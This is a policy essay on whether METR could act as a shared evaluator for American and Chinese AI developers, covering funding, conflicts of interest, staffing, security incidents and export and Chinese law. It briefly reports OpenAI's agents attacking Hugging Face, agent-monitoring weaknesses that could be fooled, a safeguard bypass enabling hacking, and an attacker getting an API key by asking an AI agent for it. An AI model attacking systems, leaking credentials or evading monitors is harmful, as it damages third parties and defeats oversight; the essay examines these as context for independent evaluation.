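Access terms have improved a great deal since METR began. In early 2023, when it was still a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, it tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out hidden abilities) and did not have the final version. METR later wrote that its early work with developers had all been under non-disclosure agreements and that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It also tried to correct a belief that it officially oversaw the leading laboratories and would warn the public if something alarming happened. In 2026 METR could publish a disagreement with Anthropic and complain about missing evidence in the same week.

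Evaluators still get these better terms only if the developer agrees to them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. The planned two days on OpenAI's premises were too few, so OpenAI invited METR back twice to review more data and run more experiments. METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI deserves some credit for the extra visits, but METR needed an invitation to make them, and an attestor that suspected a breach could hardly expect one.

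An evaluator may also lose track of a problem after leaving the developer. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI says it has patched the monitoring weaknesses that affected its live systems, but that METR has not verified this. A permanent team like the one at Anthropic would be better able to check.

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly over contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI spoke of a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

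The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details, that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, they wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

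The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had a sound reason that it can't disclose without revealing the information at issue. But an embedded evaluator relies on employees being willing to talk, and other employees can't tell from OpenAI's statement what the three did wrong. Suppose an evaluator interviews fifteen people who know of a breach, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one reveals it is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54 percent. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 2 percent, the chance that at least one reveals it falls to about 26 percent, even though the contract gives the evaluator the same access.

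An access agreement could reduce this problem by naming the subjects that staff may discuss with the evaluator and barring the company from punishing staff for discussing them. The three researchers urged OpenAI to honour its promise to let third-party safety monitors into the company. The rules would have to be clear enough for an engineer to follow without asking a manager, since asking could reveal what the engineer meant to report.

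METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It published the criticism anyway, which is to its credit. Still, a Chinese reader can't know what else METR might have written if it had not needed Anthropic's permission to come back.

Brundage and colleagues borrow a partial remedy from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a sign that something may be wrong. They also propose that independent mediators resolve access disputes quickly. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have dropped the check on its computing power, but it would have had to give METR a good reason or accept an adverse inference in the report. A company that redacted too much would face the same choice.

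An adverse inference hurts a company only if it cares about the report. Two rivals would care a great deal if each had agreed to restrain itself only while the other received good reports, so they might accept terms that no American developer has yet given METR. A rival that had already decided to cheat would have every reason to negotiate for a long list of exceptions, and the other side could learn something from that list before the first inspection.

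## Who pays the evaluators, who works for them and where

Even when a contract gives an evaluator full access and freedom to publish, readers may doubt its impartiality. An American competitor of Anthropic would ask whether METR might be lenient with Anthropic, while a Chinese developer would ask whether METR might be lenient with any American company when a Chinese one is waiting for the result. The Chinese developer may therefore find METR's donors, staff and office rather worrying even if the American competitor sees no problem with them.

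### Where METR's money comes from

METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 14, 2026, according to its *Updates* page. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it had sought roughly $15 million for 2026, about $5 million for each of three main lines of work. The new commitments are nearly five times that amount, although donors may pay them over several years. METR's first big grant, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). It was part of some $38 million for a joint project with RAND on testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

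METR names many other supporters, including foundations (Sijbrandij, Packard, Astralis, LaCentra-Sumerlin, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Expa.org) and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. It also thanks individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations, and private donors such as Dylan Field, Geoff Ralston, Steve Newman and David Farhi. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much METR depends on any one donor.

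METR refuses company money, and it also refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why donate?*. The rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding.

The companies do give METR access to their models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for model use. METR uses these for evaluations, research and engineering, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the free tokens mostly to analyse data during the November assessment of Anthropic.

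Other evaluators take payment. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Apollo Research charges market rates and keeps staff with a financial interest out of the relevant work, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025). An American competitor judging only by who pays whom would probably prefer METR to Accenture or Apollo.

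### The view from Beijing

A Chinese developer would instead notice METR's ties to Western government bodies. The British government's AI Security Institute funds METR and works with it as a partner. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. That office enforces European rules on general-purpose models, including Chinese ones. METR also belongs to the NIST consortium in the United States, though membership needn't involve money or instructions.

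METR has also advised the US government. In October 2024 it sent comments on a proposed reporting rule for advanced AI models and computing clusters to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls on AI chips. In March 2025 it suggested priorities for the White House's AI Action Plan. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony in September 2026 about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR lists all of this openly, and it is normal work for an American policy nonprofit. But the partnerships METR describes include no Chinese company or public body to balance this work.

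None of these ties shows that METR takes orders from a government. A more practical worry is whom it would warn if it found, for example, that an unreleased DeepSeek model could break into power grids. METR's stated mission includes giving the world early warnings, and the officials it knows work in London, Brussels, Washington and Sacramento. DeepSeek would want the contract to specify whom METR could warn and how much it could tell them. METR might find it hard to accept a clause that barred it from warning anyone outside China.

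The private donors would also attract attention. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, chaired an American commission on AI and national security that treated China as the main competitor. He may have no influence over METR, but a Chinese official reviewing the contract could hardly ignore the connection.

### Gyges's case against METR

The most forceful criticism of METR's independence concerns Anthropic, not China. Four days after Amodei proposed METR as an embedded evaluator, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away.

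METR had conceded part of this long before, when it wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude.

Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also disclosed that it was working from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI laboratories. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have to withdraw, and that the same should apply if the accountant's managers had done so.

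METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a test for these cases, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). METR asks its staff to write down every potential conflict in full and how the people concerned contributed, then consider whether publishing all of it would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

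This test is sensible, but METR has to imagine what a reasonable outsider would think. Someone in Berkeley may think it natural that people in a small field share an office and go to the same parties. An equally reasonable lawyer for a Chinese developer may trust the report much less. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would cost little compared with $71 million. For work involving developers in two countries, each developer could name someone to read the full list of conflicts in confidence.

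**Jobs.** METR helped to launch the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that wrote AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist includes a question about whether any evaluator is also working for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. One of the evaluators on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and so had a reason to please the company, but the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosure, which went further than the question required.

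Scientific journals usually ask about past competing interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman notes that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but that the report's checklist doesn't list his earlier job.

Such moves matter even more to rivals who are sharing secrets. An evaluator who had seen OpenAI's training plans and then took a job at Anthropic would bring that knowledge, even if the evaluation had been honest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes cool-off periods among the protocols for its four outside assessors, including METR. An attestor for two rivals would need a cool-off period that covered jobs at both companies, and probably at their competitors.

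Under AEF-1, the company under evaluation must not control the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman finds no express bar on control by a competitor. An evaluator controlled by DeepSeek could therefore inspect Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls the firm.

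**Tokens.** Gyges counts free tokens as income in kind, worth many millions of dollars. A theft from METR suggests that this valuation is about right. In March 2026 an attacker began using METR's account with a model developer and used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, a rate of more than $10 million a year. METR said it hadn't noticed partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens.

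METR can't pay salaries with free tokens, and it could probably now afford many of the tokens it needs for public models. But only a model's developer can give it access before release. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part fairly well, but it depends on Anthropic's goodwill for every assessment it makes inside the company. Paying for tokens would remove an embarrassment, but METR would still depend on Anthropic for access.

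Gyges traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and once employed several prominent METR employees in senior roles. Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut this tie, but says its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof.

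METR's public list of funders includes neither Coefficient Giving nor RAND, but it ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule them out. Some of the funders it does list have more direct links to Anthropic's investors. Jaan Tallinn, who funds many of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Some of METR's individual donors work at Jane Street, which has also invested in Anthropic.

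All of this is compatible with METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies. Its published rule excludes all donations from employees of those companies but doesn't mention investors. METR could therefore accept $5 million from an early Anthropic shareholder, who could have far more to lose from an unfavorable report than a junior employee would. METR could close much of this gap by publishing the size of each large gift and asking large donors to declare their holdings in AI companies.

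### What each reader should make of it

Gyges's facts are mostly sound, but they don't show that METR has softened a finding. In November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold, and it complained about missing evidence when Anthropic was preparing to go public. Anthropic's competitors know about these ties, yet four American companies let METR study their internal models in the spring. METR has staff and friends from more than one of those companies, which makes it less likely to favour any single one.

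The November disagreement should reassure an American competitor much more than a Chinese one. Suppose the American thinks there is a 0.5 probability that METR favours Anthropic. If an evaluator that favoured Anthropic would publish such a disagreement 20 percent of the time, and an impartial one 60 percent of the time, then

$$P(\text{favours Anthropic} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.60} = 0.25$$

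The Chinese developer suspects instead that METR would protect any American company from a Chinese rival. An evaluator with that bias would have little reason to avoid criticising Anthropic in front of an American public. If it would criticise Anthropic 55 percent of the time, the same calculation lowers the developer's suspicion only from 0.50 to about 0.48. METR could criticise American companies for years without doing much to reassure a developer in Hangzhou. Publishing a result that helped a Chinese company at an American one's expense would do more.

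The evaluators' ties to one another also reduce the value of a second opinion. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser of Transluce, another of OpenAI's four assessors. Bak-Coleman describes a small set of charities that fund many of the Forum's members, and staff who move between the charities, the evaluators and the companies. If METR and Transluce both cleared an American developer, a Chinese reader would be wise to give their reports less weight than two independent ones.

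### Fourteen developers and thirty-five employees

METR has six people inside Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes a team of six, which is to spend four months at OpenAI. If six were enough for each of fourteen developers (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and nine leading Chinese firms), covering them all would take 84 evaluators. METR had about 35 employees in September 2026, according to Gyges, and not all of them evaluate models.

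| Developers covered | Embedded evaluators | Compared with METR's 35 employees |
|---|---|---|
| One American and one Chinese | 12 | About a third |
| The five American ones | 30 | Most of them |
| The nine Chinese ones | 54 | About one and a half times as many |
| All fourteen | 84 | 2.4 times as many |

Even this is generous to METR. Its website lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides leadership and policy staff. If 84 embedded evaluators needed operations staff in the same proportion, METR would need about 108 people in total. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $54 million a year. METR's $71 million would then last about sixteen months, if it stopped all the other work that donors gave the money for.

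METR could instead send a team to each developer for a limited time. The November assessment took about 28 person-weeks, so assessing fourteen developers once each would take about 392, or a year's work for nine people working 46 weeks each. But METR would be absent from each developer for about forty weeks a year, and a company that knew the schedule could hide a month-long training run between visits. Unannounced visits, if the company agreed to them, would make hiding a run riskier.

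Gyges is therefore right that METR can't watch the whole industry, and his comparison with Anthropic's thousands of employees makes the mismatch look even worse. A first agreement between two companies would need far fewer people. Twelve evaluators and three or four support staff would cost about $7.5 million a year on the same assumption.

METR was "investing heavily in hiring" in the winter, according to its *Progress Report December* (2026). Its *Progress Report March* (2026) lists researchers from leading PhD programmes, infrastructure contractors who became employees, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit among those who joined in the spring. These hires suit METR's present research, but verifying training runs in two countries would also take staff with knowledge of data centres, accounts and Chinese.

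METR's staff page lists names and job titles but not citizenships, which names don't reliably indicate. The two developers would have to ask METR for this information, partly because American limits on what foreign nationals may see could determine who can join which team.

METR is based in Berkeley, a short drive from Anthropic and OpenAI. That helps it recruit people who understand frontier models, and explains many of the friendships that bother Gyges. A Chinese developer would probably care more that an American court can order an organisation in California to hand over its files.

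### Could METR guard two rivals' secrets?

METR had two security incidents in 2026, which it described in unusual detail (METR, 2026). In the first, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An AI model had written much of the software, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got the key to METR's account with a model developer by asking an agent for it. The attacker also set up lasting access to the server and used the stolen key for three weeks, using up the $600,000 of credits.

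METR attributes its slow response to several causes. Staff had learned to ignore many strange errors because they often occur when METR tests unreleased models at scale. Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that had hit a usage limit. And because the tokens were free, METR received no bill that would have alerted it to the usage, and it couldn't cap spending on the key.

In May attackers targeted METR. They tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to look for weaknesses. METR thinks they wanted money and perhaps access to frontier models. During the same period METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. A bug would have let a skilled user reach unpublished results, including some output from non-public models that METR had put there by mistake. METR took the service offline because of the attack and restored it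 without noticing the bug, which an outside security researcher later found and reported. The attackers had probed the same service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private.

Neither incident exposed METR's most sensitive category of information, which covers training processes, model architectures, release dates and internal incidents at the companies. An attestor's evidence would also fall into this category. METR had kept this information behind separate barriers, which held. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal systems and paid for more outside testing.

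METR takes more thorough precautions than its size might suggest. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background checks and training in which colleagues ask new staff awkward questions. Staff learn, for example, not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a few such denials would reveal which models it does have. An attestor would need the same habit. If an evaluator denied seeing a new training run at DeepSeek on Monday but declined to comment on Tuesday, the change would reveal the run.

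METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor checks whether security controls are suitably designed on a given date. For the more demanding Type II, the auditor checks whether the controls worked over several months. A rival developer should probably insist on Type II, particularly after the spring of 2026.

These attackers were apparently thieves rather than spies, and even a careful organisation of 35 people would be unwise to store both countries' computing records. The best protection is to leave the records with the developers. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic gave METR's embedded team company equipment and workspace, and a Chinese developer could do the same. Each team would read the records on the developer's machines, keep its working notes in a safe there, and send only the verdict to METR's head office. If METR also kept the two teams apart, as it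 already does on sensitive projects, a break-in at its Berkeley office would expose little.

People would still remember what they had read, and a small nonprofit has no counterintelligence staff to notice if a spy tried to bribe or befriend them. Verdicts could also leak early, which might move share prices or give a cheating company time to prepare excuses.

### Pooled money and a mixed board

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a way to pay evaluators without making them depend on one customer. Frontier companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the largest companies, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie have in mind the collapse of Enron,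 whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company.

A fee set as a percentage of spending would work badly between the two countries. At 0.05 percent, an American developer that spent $40 billion would pay $20 million and a Chinese one that spent $4 billion would pay $2 million, so 91 percent of the fund's money would come from the American side. A company that rents its computers instead of buying them might pay almost nothing. Equal fees would be simpler and look fairer. The two teams described above would cost each developer about $3.75 million a year, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

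METR would have to decide whether its ban on company money rules out a pooled fund that no single company controls. It could reasonably treat such a fund as different from a fee, but it would be giving up a rule that is easy to explain. In return, it would no longer rely on donors with shares in Anthropic for this part of its work. If the fund also chose the evaluator, neither developer could pick a friendly one. The fund could not force a developer to grant access, so both companies would have to promise it to whichever evaluator the fund chose.

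Koivula and Tlaie would also replace an evaluator that works with a single company after a set period, so that the two don't become too close. This is risky for an attestor, because each change of team increases the number of people who know the secrets. Replacing a third of the team each year might be a tolerable compromise.

A mixed board could reassure a Chinese developer more than new funding would. The American and Chinese sides might each choose two directors and agree on a chair. The board would control the budget, hear complaints about conflicts of interest and approve senior staff. It should not vote on verdicts, because either side's directors could then stall a finding that their side had cheated. An office in a third country such as Singapore would also put the attestor's files beyond the direct reach of American and Chinese courts.

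Chinese donors would balance METR's list of supporters, but they would bring the same problems in reverse. Rich Chinese people who care about AI probably own shares in Chinese AI companies, and American critics would suspect that the Chinese government had approved the gift. A Chinese evaluator wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either, since Fangcun AI has so far been clearer about who didn't pay for its study than about who did. If METR did take Chinese money, it would do best to accept modest, equal amounts from both countries and publish every donation, because one large Chinese gift could make the American government distrust it without persuading the Chinese government to trust it.

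## Whether Washington and Beijing would let the same evaluator in

A mixed board and equal fees would not help if either government kept the evaluator out. Neither government has had to decide publicly whether to let one in, because no organisation appears to have asked to inspect developers in both countries. But both have laws that would apply, and the US government used its own abruptly in June 2026.

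### The order to cut off foreign nationals

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company had no quick way to block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

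Officials were apparently worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that would let people use the model for hacking. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence for something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, and no earlier letter of this kind had covered every foreigner in the world.

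Commerce relied partly on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the order new in other ways too. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had told companies in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is generally not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department had none. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

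The government eased the controls in stages. A letter of June 26 allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the line extending this to their foreign staff. Anthropic's own foreign employees regained access to Mythos the same day, but not yet to Fable. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a post that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reproduces. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments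 or circumstances changed.

The episode lasted 18 days. If METR's embedded team had already been inside Anthropic that month with a Chinese citizen on it, the order would have barred her from the two models she most needed to study. The letter of June 26 would have helped her only if METR was on the approved list. No access agreement could have prevented this, because Anthropic can't guarantee an evaluator access that its government has forbidden. A Chinese developer waiting for her report would have had to guess whether the interruption had anything to do with the promise.

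An evaluator working in both countries could lose access in either one. If each government had an independent 10 percent chance of suspending access in any given year, the chance of three years without a suspension on either side would be $0.9^6$, or about 53 percent.

Commerce could also send an is-informed letter to the evaluator, telling METR that it needed a licence before working with DeepSeek. Commerce doesn't publish these letters, so if METR then withdrew, DeepSeek and its American rival might not learn why.

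### What a Chinese member of the team could read

The June order built on an older idea in American law, that someone can export technology without sending anything abroad. *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If sending it to that country would require a licence, releasing it to that person in the United States requires one too.

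SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, counts reading plans and talking about them as exports, even if nobody copies a file. It doesn't count releasing a finished program in machine-readable form, which is partly why treating the use of a finished model as an export was such a departure.

The deemed-export rules exempt American citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*. A METR team at Google, which designs its own AI chips, might include two Chinese citizens, one with a green card and the other with a work visa. The first could read a chip design, but Google would probably need a licence before showing it to the second. The evaluator can therefore employ Chinese staff, but their immigration status would determine which files each could open. The June order applied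 to people whom the ordinary rules would have exempted.

Most of what an attestor needs is probably not controlled technology. To check that an outsider reviewed every large training run, the team would read dates, run sizes, computing logs and review papers, which reveal a company's plans but not how to build anything. Detailed training methods would be a harder case. BIS created a control category for model weights in a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce. BIS formally deleted the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That makes a shared evaluator's work slightly easier, although the June order never relied on the category.

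The export rules generally don't apply to published information, so an attestor that published its verdict would run less legal risk than one that sent the same verdict privately to DeepSeek.

The November rule makes Singapore harder to use as a neutral base. Anyone shipping advanced AI chips there now needs an American licence, unless the user's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. METR could therefore equip a Singapore office with servers more easily than a new body headquartered there could, although China would prefer the new body. Renting computers in America would avoid the problem for most tests.

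Another part of the rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing "to or for" companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. An evaluator testing a DeepSeek model would rarely need that many. But the threshold applies to the data centre as a whole, so a cloud company that already served Chinese customers might ask whether the test was "for" DeepSeek, particularly if DeepSeek was paying.

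### Anthropic's ownership ban

Anthropic restricts Chinese access more tightly than the law requires. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic doesn't sell, such as China, including companies anywhere that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such a country. Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that no other frontier company had gone so far (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

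METR has no owners, so a test based on ownership wouldn't exclude it, even if Chinese nominees held half the seats on its board. But Anthropic's reasons would still apply. The company argued that Chinese law can compel firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that firms would struggle to resist "regardless of where they operate" or what their people wanted. An evaluator with an office in Beijing would face much the same pressure, as would an employee in California whose parents live in Wuhan.

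The ban would be a more direct obstacle to paired evaluators. A Beijing evaluator that wanted to repeat METR's tests on a Claude model would need an exception from Anthropic. Because the ban is company policy and not law, Anthropic could grant one by contract, though after June it would surely ask the Commerce Department first.

### Could the evaluator help DeepSeek?

An evaluator working inside a company learns what would make that company's models safer. If METR found that the software DeepSeek uses to monitor its agents was as easy to fool as Anthropic's had been, it could report that the monitoring failed. But explaining how Anthropic had fixed the same weakness would pass on a trade secret and possibly controlled technology.

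Washington would have mixed feelings about such help. Escaped Chinese AI agents could attack American computers as easily as Chinese ones, so better monitoring in Hangzhou is good for both countries. But measures that contain agents also tend to block spies, including American ones. And some of an evaluator's best tools, such as software that helps a model use its full abilities in a test, would also help a developer build a stronger product.

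Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the People's Liberation Army has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. American rules restrict what citizens may do for foreign military intelligence, even when they export nothing, so an official who disliked the project could argue that advising DeepSeek came too close to such work. The difficulty is more immediate with Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu, because the United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025. Suppliers need a licence to send it American technology subject to export rules, and they usually don't get one.

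An attestor could avoid most of this by giving no advice. It would tell DeepSeek whether the company had kept its promise, point to published research if asked, and leave the repairs to somebody else. It would also never have to inspect controls it had helped design. This would frustrate METR's staff, who presumably want models everywhere to be safer and might have to watch a Chinese team struggle with a problem that METR knew how to solve.

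### A foreign nonprofit in China

METR's nonprofit status helps it in America but is a burden in China. A foreign company can set up a Chinese subsidiary under ordinary business law, but a foreign nonprofit comes under the Law on the Administration of Activities of Overseas Non-Governmental Organisations, in force since January 2017. Under that law, the Ministry of Public Security and its provincial departments, which run the police, register foreign nonprofits, inspect them every year and can shut them down.

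To open an office in China, METR would need a sponsor, which Chinese law calls a professional supervisory unit. Only certain government departments and bodies they authorise can be sponsors. METR would have to show that it had been active outside China for at least two years, which it could do. If the sponsor agreed, METR would apply to the police. Each year it would send the sponsor a plan of its projects and spending for the year ahead, and later a report with audited accounts. If the police suspected a violation, they could question staff, enter the office and copy documents.

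The law allows foreign nonprofits to work in science and technology, among other fields, but bars them from political activities and from conducting or funding for-profit activities. It doesn't define "political activities", so it's unclear whether checking a promise between DeepSeek and Anthropic would count. METR would call it technical work, but a Chinese official who saw the promise as part of a contest between states could reasonably disagree.

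METR could avoid opening an office by filing for a temporary activity, which may last up to a year. It would need a Chinese partner to file with the police at least 15 days in advance. Article 16 limits partners to state bodies, officially recognised people's organisations, public institutions and registered social organisations, so a company such as DeepSeek could not invite METR in by itself. Tsinghua University, a public institution, could do it, and so could the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry that already tests Chinese models. A university would probably look more independent to an American reader, though both answer to the state.

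Another possibility is Article 53, which exempts cooperation between foreign and Chinese research institutions in natural science and engineering from the usual registration and leaves it to separate rules. METR and Tsinghua might qualify if they developed a test together. But reading DeepSeek's computing records would be hard to present as joint research, because DeepSeek is neither a university nor a research institute.

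The same law would restrict paired evaluators, which were supposed to need less permission. Under Article 32, no one in China may accept money or commissions from a foreign nonprofit that has neither registered nor filed. If METR paid Fangcun AI to run extra tests in Beijing without registering or filing, Fangcun would be breaking Chinese law. Each evaluator would have to find its own funding, or METR would need a Chinese partner anyway.

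METR can still download the weights of Chinese models, test them in California and publish what it finds, as it has done with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The law begins to matter when an evaluator wants to talk to engineers or see records in China.

### Taking the verdict out of China

A registered evaluator would still have to get its conclusion out of China. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires regulators to draw up catalogues of "important data", whose loss or misuse could harm national security or the economy. A company generally needs the internet regulator to complete a security assessment before it sends such data abroad. Under rules from 2024, a company can assume that its data isn't important for this purpose until a regulator notifies it otherwise or publishes a catalogue that includes the data. DeepSeek's lawyers would probably still want regulators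 to confirm in writing whether training records count as important data before letting a foreign evaluator take notes.

Article 36 of the same law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without permission. If an American court ordered METR to produce such data, METR might be unable to obey both countries' laws. It could protect itself by leaving the files in China and taking out only a one-word verdict, which contains almost no data.

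China's revised Anti-Espionage Law is more worrying because it is vaguer. Before July 2023, the law mainly protected state secrets and intelligence. The revision added other "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, without defining those interests. It also made it easier for state security officers to inspect suspects' electronic devices. An attestor would collect information about a company of great national importance for a foreign rival to act on. Even an honest official might struggle to distinguish this from what the law prohibits.

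In 2023 Chinese authorities took action against foreign firms that look into Chinese companies. In March police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates businesses for investors, and detained its five Chinese employees there. The city's statistics bureau later imposed penalties of about $1.5 million on Mintz for conducting 37 foreign-related investigations without approval. Mintz announced in March 2025 that China had released all five employees. In April 2023 police questioned staff of the American consultancy Bain in Shanghai. In May state television showed officers searching the offices of Capvision, a firm that arranges paid conversations between investors and industry experts.

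Like Capvision, an evaluator depends on asking knowledgeable employees about things that outsiders don't know. An evaluator that DeepSeek had invited would be in a better position than Capvision, because it would have the company's consent and the authorities would know its purpose in advance. But a company can consent only to the release of its own secrets, so DeepSeek's consent would be little protection if an official later decided that a training record concerned national security.

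The police detained Mintz's local staff, not its managers in New York. METR would need Chinese speakers in China, and they would bear most of the risk if relations between the two countries got worse. A careful evaluator would tell candidates this before hiring them. Some would turn down the job, and those who accepted might hesitate to report that a Chinese developer had broken its promise.

Before the inspection began, the evaluator could ask the authorities to approve the form of its report and to let it publish its verdict on a fixed date, whatever the verdict was. This would prevent officials from approving favorable reports and holding back unfavorable ones. Beijing might refuse, but the American developer would then know that before it had given up any training time.

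### Chips that a developer might not want to show

A Chinese developer has a reason to keep out an American evaluator, whatever its government thinks. To find a hidden training run, the evaluator has to account for the company's computing power, so it would learn which chips the company uses. Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories have kept close to the American frontier partly by exploiting loopholes in chip export controls and illicitly training on the output of American models. If METR inspected a company that had done this, the company's records would contain the evidence.

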